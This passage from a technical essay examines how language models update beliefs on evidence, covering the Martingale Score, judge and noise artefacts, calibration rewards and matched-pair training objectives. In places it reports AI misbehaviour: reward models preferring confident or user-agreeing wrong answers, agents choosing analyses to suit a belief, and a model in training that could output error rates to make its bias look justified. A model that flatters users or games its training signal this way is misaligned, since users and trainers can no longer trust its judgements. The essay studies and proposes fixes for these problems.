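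The one-sided prompt was partly a check on the score, since it should produce entrenchment. In forecasting, it doubled the average score. In paper review, it lowered the average to about zero, and the scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were significantly negative. Perhaps when a model commits fully in its first sentence, its apparent belief can't move any further in that direction. Still, the score doesn't measure entrenchment well on paper-review questions, because it fell when models followed an instruction to be entrenched.

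The effect of debate is also hard to judge from these numbers. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, and in forecasting none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. In paper review, though, the average score was higher with debate than without it. The scores with and without debate may not be comparable, because a debate turn may contain much more argument than a step of ordinary reasoning.

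### Whose belief the score measures

He and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to read each chain of reasoning and assign a probability after every step. They didn't ask the models being tested for probabilities, because models' stated confidence is often unreliable. They told the judge to report its own belief, as an independent observer, given the steps so far. Strictly speaking, the scores therefore measure how the reasoning changes GPT-4o's belief.

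This could make the model's belief appear to drift when it doesn't. Suppose a model stays 90% sure throughout and sets out its four arguments one at a time. The judge might go from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% as it reads them, which would look like a belief reinforcing itself.

The judge also received the whole chain at once and filled in all the probabilities together, although it was instructed to use only the steps up to each point. If the ending still influenced its earlier estimates, chains that finished high would also get slightly higher starting probabilities, and high starting beliefs would then seem to predict a rise.

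He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of other judges. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 for three other models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for two people, who between them rated 38 problems. This is decent agreement about how convincing the reasoning is, but it doesn't address either of the problems described above, because the people did the same task as GPT-4o.

The models also did not search for new evidence in the experiment, so it tested how they react to their own reasoning. A model could be stubborn in that setting and still respond properly to a new study.

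### When the first answer was only too cautious

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to each event in a group where 80% happen, and a 40% probability to each event in a group where 20% happen. It then receives decisive evidence about each event, such as the official result, and changes its probability to 100% if the event happened or 0% if it didn't.

| First answer | How often the events happen | Average belief after the evidence | Average change |
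|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 80% | +20 points |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | −20 points |

The average change differs by 40 points between two groups whose first answers differ by 20, so the slope is 2. The model handled the evidence perfectly, and its only mistake was that its first answers were too close to 50%. In the first group, 20 of every hundred events didn't happen, and the model dropped from 60% to zero for each of those. Interpreting the slope as entrenchment would therefore wrongly suggest that the model was enormously entrenched.

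When the evidence is decisive, the score measures whether the first answers were calibrated, not how the model treats evidence. This is because the score equals the slope from regressing the outcomes on the first answers, minus one, which here is 3 − 1 = 2.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the model had assigned 90% and 10% to events that happen 70% and 30% of the time, the same perfect handling of evidence would give a slope of −0.5. A model with overconfident first answers could therefore be quite entrenched and still have a slope of zero.

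Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that language models often give timid first answers, such as 60% when the true probability is 85%. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, and they correct for it by moving the forecasts away from 50%. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a similar correction, multiplying log-odds by √3 (which turns 60% into 67%), made forecasts slightly worse.

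Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the subject. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. So a tester can't assume that underconfident first answers explain a positive score, or that they don't.

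He and colleagues' forecasting results give some evidence both for and against the idea that the drift is just underconfident forecasts becoming more confident. They compared the absolute value of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always saying 50% gets 0.25. Combinations of model, prompt and method with larger Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with one above 0.25. If the drift were just underconfident forecasts becoming more confident, larger Martingale Scores should have gone with better forecasts.

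On the other hand, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, which is what one would expect if some first answers were too timid. The link with accuracy is also a comparison between setups, and a setup could have both faults for some other reason. I'd trust the interpretation as entrenchment more in forecasting than elsewhere*—*

most of the r/ChangeMyView questions have no outcome to check, and He and colleagues did not establish the link for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves so noisy.

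### Noise in the measured prior

Random error in measuring a belief pushes the score down. Suppose a model's belief stays at 60%, but the tester measures it as 70% the first time and 60% the second. The belief then seems to have started high and fallen. If the first reading were too low, the belief would seem to have started low and risen. Over many questions, this looks like overreaction, even if no belief has changed.

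Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the formula. If the errors in successive readings are independent,

measured slope = (true slope × variance of true beliefs − variance of the noise) / (variance of true beliefs + variance of the noise)

Suppose the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors in the readings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so a perfectly fair model would score −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. A model with real entrenchment of 0.1 would score −0.12, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it overreacts.

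The remedy is to use the reading from one step earlier. Its error has nothing to do with the errors in the two readings that make up the change, so

corrected slope = covariance of the change with the earlier reading / covariance of the current reading with the earlier reading

Akke and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated reader who follows Bayes' rule exactly, adding noise to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts, and the corrected slope was 0.002, consistent with zero. (Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem during a search for bugs, though its proposed fix was only partial.) The correction fails if the errors persist from one reading to the next, as they might when a judge misunderstands the whole chain of reasoning.

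Independent noise can't explain the positive scores that He et al. reported, because it would have lowered them. It could have hidden entrenchment in the setups that scored near zero.

With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues found that all five models overreacted to new results on every dataset in the analysis, the opposite of entrenchment. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemical or biological experiments, saw the results, and chose again for ten rounds. GPT-5-mini estimated from their reasoning how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination. The models overreacted even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels, so the effect didn't depend on expert knowledge. Their beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

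The two studies may both be right, since the models in He et al. received no new evidence as they reasoned, while these models received new data every round. But the earlier problem applies here too. If the models' first guesses about the best ingredients were overconfident, their beliefs should have fallen once data arrived, and a fair reader with the same guesses would also have had a negative slope.

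### Checks that separate the explanations

The most useful check is to compare the final beliefs with what happened. If a model's first answers were only underconfident, its final beliefs will be calibrated. The reader who counts the prior twice will be miscalibrated after a result against H, giving H a probability of 81% when it is true 67% of the time.

A tester can also correct the first answers before calculating the slope. If events given 60% happened 80% of the time on past questions, the tester replaces 60% with 80% on a new set. In the example above, this lowers the slope from 2 to zero. A slope that is still positive after this correction is much better evidence of entrenchment. Both checks need known outcomes, or right answers that a program can compute, as in the generated conversations of Sadhu and colleagues.

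To handle noise, the tester can ask for each belief several times in separate conversations. The tester can then use one set of readings as the prior in the regression and another to calculate the change, so that the same error doesn't enter both.

It also helps to split the evidence by strength. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If a model did the same, the two errors could cancel out in a single slope.

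Another test compares how much a belief moves with how much certainty it gains. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief b, and uncertainty as b × (1 − b). For a rational reader, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without becoming more certain is moving too much. In a dataset of over three thousand people forecasting world events, beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Noise also inflates measured movement, although Augenblick and Rabin note that noise is a fault worth detecting if it reflects fluctuations in the person's real beliefs.

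Their test shares a limitation with the Martingale Score. Overweighting the prior and underweighting the evidence both make beliefs move too little, so the test can't distinguish a biased reader from one who underreacts to evidence in both directions.

Both tests can also miss political bias. Suppose a model's beliefs drift 5 points towards whatever one party would like to be true, and the model initially rates that party's favoured claims as likely as the other party's. The drift is unrelated to the starting beliefs, so the Martingale Score is zero. But under the martingale property, no information the model already has should predict the average change in its beliefs, including which party would welcome a claim. A tester can therefore look for the drift by labelling each claim with the party that would welcome it and comparing the average changes. The test needs many unrelated questions,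 because a year of good news for one party would cause the same drift in a fair model.

### Updating too little in both directions

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measuring the model's likelihoods as well as its beliefs. In one of their items, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. The researchers used the model's token probabilities to calculate the odds on Austen before and after the remark. In separate runs, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the remark if the favourite was Austen and if it was Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds should equal the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities.

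The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in belief that Bayes' rule requires and the observed change, measured over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and conversation history. It ranged from 0.48 for a tiny version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The trend is strong, but the models are small by current standards, and none was trained as a chat assistant.

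Correlation is unaffected by scale, so a model that always changed its beliefs by exactly half as much as it should would get a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues chose it anyway because a measure based on error size has a worse flaw. It gives a perfect score to a model that assigns every possible token the same probability.

They also fitted a line relating the observed changes to the required ones. Its slope should be 1, but it was lower in every model they tested, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models for which they list it. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should quadruple the odds only about doubles them.

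They couldn't fully explain the shortfall. The slope was lower for remarks that the models found less probable, which suggests that the choice of evidence contributed. Noise may have contributed too. The required changes are calculated from the probabilities that the models gave to the wording of the evidence, and random error in those probabilities would lower the slope, so the real shortfall is probably smaller than it looks.

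Even if all of it is real, moving too little isn't the same as favouring a side. Compare the reader who gives all evidence half its weight with the one who counts the prior twice, both starting 90% sure of H:

| Reader | Change in log-odds after a result for H | Change in log-odds after a result against H |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | +1.48 | −1.48 |
| Gives all evidence half its weight | +0.74 | −0.74 |
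| Counts the prior twice | +1.82 | −0.74 |

A tester who showed these readers only the study against H couldn't tell the sluggish reader from the biased one, because both move half as far as they should. Once they have also seen the study for H, the sluggish reader is back at 90%, while the biased one has gone up to 96%. The sluggish reader needs twice as much evidence to be persuaded, whichever side the evidence supports.

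Imran and colleagues' single slope combines evidence for and against the option the model already preferred. Their data are public, so it would be easy to separate the two groups and fit a line to each. Two equal slopes below 1 would mean that the model updates too little regardless of which option the evidence supports. A steeper slope for evidence supporting the preferred option would suggest asymmetric scrutiny.

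## Training a model to apply one standard to both sides

If a test shows that a model responds more to evidence for one side, its developer will want to train the difference away. Knowing where the difference came from helps, and the two most likely sources are the text the model learned from and the ratings that shaped its answers.

Developers train language models on many scientific papers, and journals mostly publish positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result, against 44% of papers that a journal had promised to publish regardless of the result. It also cites a sample in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the experiments that found nothing.

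Lee suggests that models trained on this literature overestimate how often experiments succeed. Suppose half of all experiments succeed, and researchers publish every success but only a third of the failures. Then 75% of published experiments are successes, and a model that treated them as representative would start from a prior of 75% instead of 50%. It would assign too low a probability to failures and rate them as more likely to have hidden flaws. That would lower its quality ratings for null results, though its log-odds could still move equally far in both directions.

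This is only a proposal. Lee describes an experiment that would test part of it but hasn't run it. Models would see how 200 to 500 completed clinical trials were set up and estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee also cites evidence from chemistry, where adding failed reactions to the training data made a model's predictions more accurate. So leaving out failures can make a model less accurate, but nobody has shown that it makes models harsher on null results.

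The evidence about ratings is stronger. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the user had suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right.

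A reward for agreement could teach a model to favour the user's side, and a reward for confidence could also favour one side. The reader of the wage-subsidy study who starts at 90% goes up to 97.5% after a welcome result and down to 67% after an unwelcome one. The second answer is less confident, so a reward for confidence would discourage the model from giving it. But Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with these reward models to see whether the language models picked up the biases, and the reward models scored answers to exam questions, not reviews of evidence.

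### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The company wants Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. The document describes honesty as partly a matter of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", which comes close to a rule against motivated reasoning. On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude by default to be "unbiased and even-handed", stay accurate, use neutral terms, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. A business that builds on Claude can turn this balance off, for example for debate practice.

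A model can give both sides a hearing without judging them by one standard. For example, it could give each side five paragraphs and still demand much more of one side's studies. A fair summary can also be lopsided, as it should be if eight of ten sound studies find that rent control reduces the supply of housing. The condition about consensus helps in such cases, but only if the model has judged fairly whether there is a consensus.

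OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also added guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend and prefer. This makes even-handed scrutiny a bit harder, because the same context often reveals which result a user hopes for. A model should use that context to decide what help to give, but not to decide how much a study counts.

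In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A matched pair is an unusual kind of difficult case because a review of either member of the pair can look reasonable by itself.

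Both companies distinguish these aims from what their models do. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. OpenAI did measure how well its models followed an earlier version, using a set of typical and difficult prompts, and reported preliminary but significant improvements. But scoring answers one at a time can't reveal a double standard, because that requires comparing two answers.

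### Teaching a model to test its own guess

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tried to reduce a related bias, the habit of looking only for evidence that fits one's current guess. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 is told that it fits, but learns very little. Only six of the 29 were right the first time they announced a rule.

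In the version for models, a game might start with 79, 43, 31. This triple fits four rules, any of which could be the hidden one: all three numbers are prime, no number is larger than the one before it, all three are positive, or at least one is prime. In each round the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple and learns whether it fits, for up to 45 rounds. Suppose the model guesses "all prime" when the rule is "no number is larger than the one before it". If it proposes 89, 67, 2, it learns that the triple fits and keeps its wrong guess, whereas 90, 66, 4 would also fit but would refute the guess, because those numbers aren't prime.

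Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with and without extended thinking. Each model proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 triples that contradicted its guess for every triple that fitted it. Models that proposed a larger share of contradicting triples tended to find the rule more often, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Extended thinking helped all three Qwen3 models find the rule, but it must have done so in some other way, because it made them propose fewer contradicting triples.

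The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model had to choose a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Under the second, it had to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. For the six models that produce long reasoning before answering, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For the other five, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

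Instructions against bias can backfire elsewhere too. Huang and colleagues found that such instructions made models much less likely to favour the first option in a list, but slightly worse at judging probability. They also tried activation steering, which subtracts a direction associated with a bias from the network's internal activity. This cut biased answers by 26% to 32%, though one model lost up to 19 percentage points on tests of other abilities.

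Since users can't be expected to add the right instruction every time, Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to behave as if it were there:

1. A "teacher" model played 1,600 games with the instruction to think in opposites, which produced 72,000 proposals along with the reasoning behind them.
2. The researchers put the ordinary prompt, without the instruction, in front of each proposal.
3. They trained a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and proposal, token by token.

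After training on games it had played with the instruction, a Qwen3 model did about as well without the instruction as it previously had with it. A small model that learned from a larger one nearly tripled its success rate.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In one, the model put objects on a machine to work out which ones switched it on, and under what rule. The trained models did better than the originals, but not as well as models that got the instruction for that task. In another, the models attempted hard maths problems and got up to five more tries if their first answer was wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model's final score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, rose from 33% to 60%. The 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the higher scores may partly reflect better first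 attempts.

The transfer to maths is impressive, since the training contained only number games. But Jhaveri and colleagues point out that they studied how models choose evidence, not how they interpret it. No model had to judge the quality of a piece of evidence. This training might well help the agents in Miao and colleagues' study, which picked their analyses to suit a belief. It's much less clear that it would help a model that is given a finished study to evaluate.

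### Rewarding calibrated confidence

When developers train models to reason, they often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state its confidence, q, and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

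c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score. At 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong answer earns −0.64. The next table shows the expected reward for an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
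| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The model does best by reporting 70%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its actual probability. With honest reports, the average reward is the square of the chance of being correct, here 0.7² = 0.49, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. Suppose the second part were the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would score 0.5 + log(0.5), or −0.19, on average. It could score higher by attaching 0% confidence to an answer that is certain to be wrong, which would score zero.

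Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that can only be answered by combining two paragraphs. They often removed one or both, so the model had to detect when its evidence was incomplete. After ordinary training, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62% instead of 63%). On six other question sets, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward.

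So a reward for correctness alone can make a model's confidence less trustworthy on new questions, and a calibration reward can prevent this. The remaining 21 points are still a lot, however. A model can also be well calibrated overall and still favor one side. Damani and colleagues had no reason to look for such a slant, because their questions had no welcome or unwelcome answers.

### Rewarding what the evidence supports

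A reward based on outcomes favours the fair reader only on average. After an unwelcome result, a fair reader of the wage-subsidy study should go down to 67%, while a biased reader who counts the prior twice stops at 81%. In the two-thirds of cases where the subsidy turns out to work, the biased reader gets the better Brier score (0.04 instead of 0.11). In the remaining third, the biased reader does much worse (0.66 instead of 0.45). The averages are 0.24 for the biased reader and 0.22 for the fair one, so a model would need many examples to learn the difference.

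A trainer who knew that 67% was the right answer could reward the model for being close to it, whatever happened later. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does something like this with puzzles. In one, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so it must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with equal probability. An agent that answers "cup 4" at this point is guessing, but an outcome reward would give it full marks half the time.

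The simulator has access to the game's rules and everything the agent has seen, so it can calculate the exact probability of each answer at every step. Sin and colleagues used these probabilities to build an ideal player, and rewarded each move according to how likely the ideal player was to make it. Lifting another cup earned 0 and guessing cup 4 earned −7.42, whether or not the cylinder was under that cup.

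They trained three small models that can read images and tested them on three sets of tasks, two of which were not used in training. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. Two standard methods that rewarded only the outcome lowered it by 1 and 5 points. On the training games, the share of episodes in which the agent answered with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51%, averaged over the models.

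But the agents mostly learned when to answer, not how to read evidence. With the same amount of evidence, a trained agent's answers were no more accurate than the original model's. Before each move, the agents wrote down which answers they still considered possible. When Sin and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of this list, the one model they tried this on did no better at the training games and did worse at the other games.

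For reviews of evidence, though, the stated belief is the thing we care about, so the list matters more than the score. In five of six comparisons, agents that got a reward for both the list and the move wrote a correct list more often than agents that got a reward for the move alone. The two versions didn't always train on the same amount of data, so I'd call this encouraging but no more than that*—*

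the test of whether a reward can make a stated belief fairer has to measure the belief itself.

The method needs an exact probability, which nobody has for a real study of a wage subsidy. A trainer could compute one for invented evidence, such as studies of a made-up compound with stated error rates, or the conversations that Sadhu and colleagues generate. It is unknown whether a model trained on such evidence would treat real, politically charged studies more fairly.

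### Imitating a better answer

A trainer who can compute the right probability can also show it to the model. Sin and colleagues describe the Bayesian teaching of Qiu and colleagues (2026) as fine-tuning a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant. For the wage-subsidy study, the trainer would write a program that starts at 90%, applies the likelihood ratio of 4.4 and answers 97.5% or 67%, depending on the study's result. The trainer would then fine-tune the model to reproduce the program's answers for thousands of studies with different priors and error rates. The target answers should be the program's probabilities rather than the eventual truth, or the model would learn to sound certain on evidence that doesn't justify it.

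As a comparison, Sin and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate the moves of their ideal player, but this improved performance by only about 2 percentage points on average. The result is a reason not to assume that copying a good reasoner's answers will pass on its reasoning. It isn't a fair test of Bayesian teaching, though, because they used only games that ended in a win and trained on moves without any stated belief.

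Consistency training doesn't need a right answer at all. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't matter:

1. The model reviews the wage-subsidy study for a user who expresses no opinion.
2. The trainer adds a remark to the prompt, such as "these schemes have always been a waste of money".
3. The model learns to give its original review in response to the new prompt.

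This training resembles the distillation by Jhaveri and colleagues, in which a model also learned to give the answer to one prompt in response to another. Their results are some reason to think this training could work, but they are not a test of it.

Consistency training has an obvious weakness, because its target is the model's own review for the neutral user. If that review is already harsher on studies that find a loss, training will preserve the asymmetry. The trainer also has to choose the pairs with care, because some remarks should change the review. If the job-centre worker says that caseworkers overrode the lottery, for example, a model that has learned to ignore every remark will ignore this one too. Ma and colleagues found that models already discount evidence when it comes from a user.

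The method can't be applied directly to a matched pair. The two versions of the study support opposite conclusions, so the model's probabilities should differ. Training it to give the same probability for both would teach it to disregard the result. The two updates should instead be the same size.

### Correcting the reward model

If the asymmetry comes from a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement, a developer could repair the reward model before using it. Fein and colleagues tried a simple repair in which they averaged a reward model's internal activity over answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure" and over the same answers without those words. They took the difference between the averages as the direction for hedging and removed that direction before the model computed its score.

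This repair worked fairly well for confidence. One test measured whether a reward model prefers high-confidence statements when it has the right answer and low-confidence ones when it doesn't. For one of the five reward models, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. The same repair failed for agreement, because Fein and colleagues couldn't make the reward models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing some other problem.

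*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds the correction into the training of the reward model. A small second network learns to identify which of two responses has the unwanted feature from the reward model's internal activity. The reward model learns to predict people's preferences while making the second network's task as hard as possible. In principle, this can handle more complicated patterns than removing a single direction can.

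To test it on sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 40% of the pairs in a training set, and 70% of the time it was the response that people had preferred. They then added the phrase only to the worse responses in a test set. An ordinary reward model picked the better response 82.6% of the time, and the corrected one 88.6%. The correction helped, but it only had to handle a fixed phrase added to responses at random. When agreement affects which flaws a review mentions and how much it emphasizes them, it is much harder to mark and therefore to remove.

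Correcting for the conclusion itself would be a mistake, because a reward model that couldn't detect whether a review favored or opposed the subsidy also couldn't reward the model for reaching the conclusion that the evidence supports.

### An objective for matched pairs

None of these methods aims directly at asymmetric scrutiny, but a trainer could combine parts of them. The Brier score would apply to questions with known answers, for example early studies whose claims a much larger trial has since tested. A penalty would apply to matched pairs. Write u for the change in the model's log-odds after the result for H and d for the change after the result against it, which is normally negative. The model would then minimise

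loss = average of (stated probability − outcome)² + λ × average of (u + d)²

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A fair reader of the wage-subsidy study has u = 1.48 and d = −1.48, so the penalty is zero. The table works out the loss for the earlier readers, all starting at 90%, with λ set to 0.02.

| Reader | Brier score | u + d | Penalty, (u + d)² | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.073 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
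| Gives all evidence half its weight | 0.078 | 0 | 0 | 0.078 |
| Counts the prior twice | 0.078 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.101 |
| Ignores all evidence | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Overreacts twofold | 0.104 | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |

The penalty alone would be useless, because it gives a perfect score to four of the five readers, including the one who ignores all the evidence. That reader is the easiest of the four for a model to copy, since the model only has to repeat its prior. The Brier score alone ranks the fair reader first but barely distinguishes the biased reader from the one who is sluggish in both directions. Using the penalty and the Brier score together separates all five readers.

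The penalty needs a correction when studies go wrong more often in one direction. In the earlier example, where careless researchers usually report a benefit, a fair reader moves up by 1.19 and down by 2.03. The sum is −0.84, so the uncorrected penalty would add 0.014 to the fair reader's loss, about three times what counting the prior twice adds to the Brier score. The trainer should subtract the sum that the error rates imply, which makes the penalty term (u + d + 0.84)² in this case. The error rates should come from records of past studies rather than from the model in training, which could learn to output whatever rates make its bias look justified.

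Even a fair model will give slightly different probabilities from run to run, and squaring u + d turns that noise into a penalty, which the model could reduce by giving stock answers. To avoid this, the trainer can measure u + d twice, in separate sets of conversations, and multiply the two results. The product still penalizes consistent bias, while independent errors cancel out on average.

### Ways to train the wrong thing

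Training the model to give both versions of a study the same quality rating would be simpler, but it would remove a legitimate use of prior knowledge. In the worked example, 80% of the studies that support H are reliable, but only 40% of those that contradict it are. If the model had to give one figure for both, its best choice would be 70%, which would greatly overstate the reliability of the contrary studies to users. A trainer can safely require equal answers only on questions that the text settles, such as whether a one-year follow-up is long enough.

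Mixing up the two halves of the objective would do even more damage. Suppose a large trial has shown that the subsidy works, and the trainer scores both versions of the study against that outcome. The model then gets the best score by answering 100% after either version. It learns the right answer about wage subsidies, but it also learns to ignore a study that finds a loss, which is an extreme form of the bias the trainer wanted to remove. An invented reversal has no outcome, so the Brier score shouldn't be applied to it.

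If all the training studies are about equally good, a model could also learn to move its log-odds by 1.5 in whichever direction the result points, without reading the method, and still get a nearly perfect score. The correct shift is 2.55 for a study with a 95% chance of being reliable, but only 0.55 for one with a 30% chance. The penalty doesn't correct this, because shifts of 1.5 up and 1.5 down always cancel. The training set therefore needs studies of very different quality, including some that are worthless.

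The model might also become fair only when someone shows it a short abstract and asks for a probability. Its written reviews could still list six flaws in one version of the abstract and two in the other, because the training objective doesn't depend on them. A user who asks only for a review would be no better off. Adding reviews to the training would help, but a person or a model would have to grade them, and a grader with the usual bias toward conclusions it agrees with could reintroduce the problem.

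### A test on material the model hasn't seen

To find out whether a model has learned a standard or just a format, the training and the test have to differ in more than their wording. A trainer could use only short abstracts on medicine and chemistry, and only questions about probability. The test would then use:

- political topics, with the results centred on the model's own median estimate so that both are equally surprising
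- full papers, some with a planted flaw, for which the model writes a review before giving a probability in a separate conversation that includes the review
- users who welcome or dislike the result, ministries that hope for one, and cases in which the model has already committed itself to an answer
- ordinary work that doesn't look like a test, such as summarising a folder of twenty studies, one of which exists in two versions

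The tester would compare the trained model with the original, with the original plus an instruction to consider the opposite result, and with a model that had the same training without the penalty. If the last of these improves just as much, the matched pairs added nothing. Here are some invented results, in log-odds, for the original and two trained models:

| | Original | Learned the format | Learned the standard |
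|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry (u + d), short abstracts on medicine | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Asymmetry, short abstracts on politics | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Asymmetry, after a full review on politics | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Extra movement for strong studies over weak ones | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both trained models look excellent in the first two rows, and the second row could be mistaken for a test of transfer because its topics are new. Only the third row distinguishes the two models. The last row has to stay near 2.0, because a model that had stopped responding to evidence would also have small numbers in the other three. The tester should also check calibration separately for welcome and unwelcome claims, and make sure that the model still accepts corrections from users who are right.

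None of the training experiments described here included such a test, and it's unclear whether anyone has run one. Jhaveri and colleagues came closest, by training on number games and testing on machines and maths, but none of their tasks involved a matched pair. A first step would need no new training, because Damani and colleagues have released their models. A tester could give the same matched pairs to the model trained on correctness alone and the model trained on both correctness and the Brier score, and check whether better calibration also makes scrutiny more symmetric.
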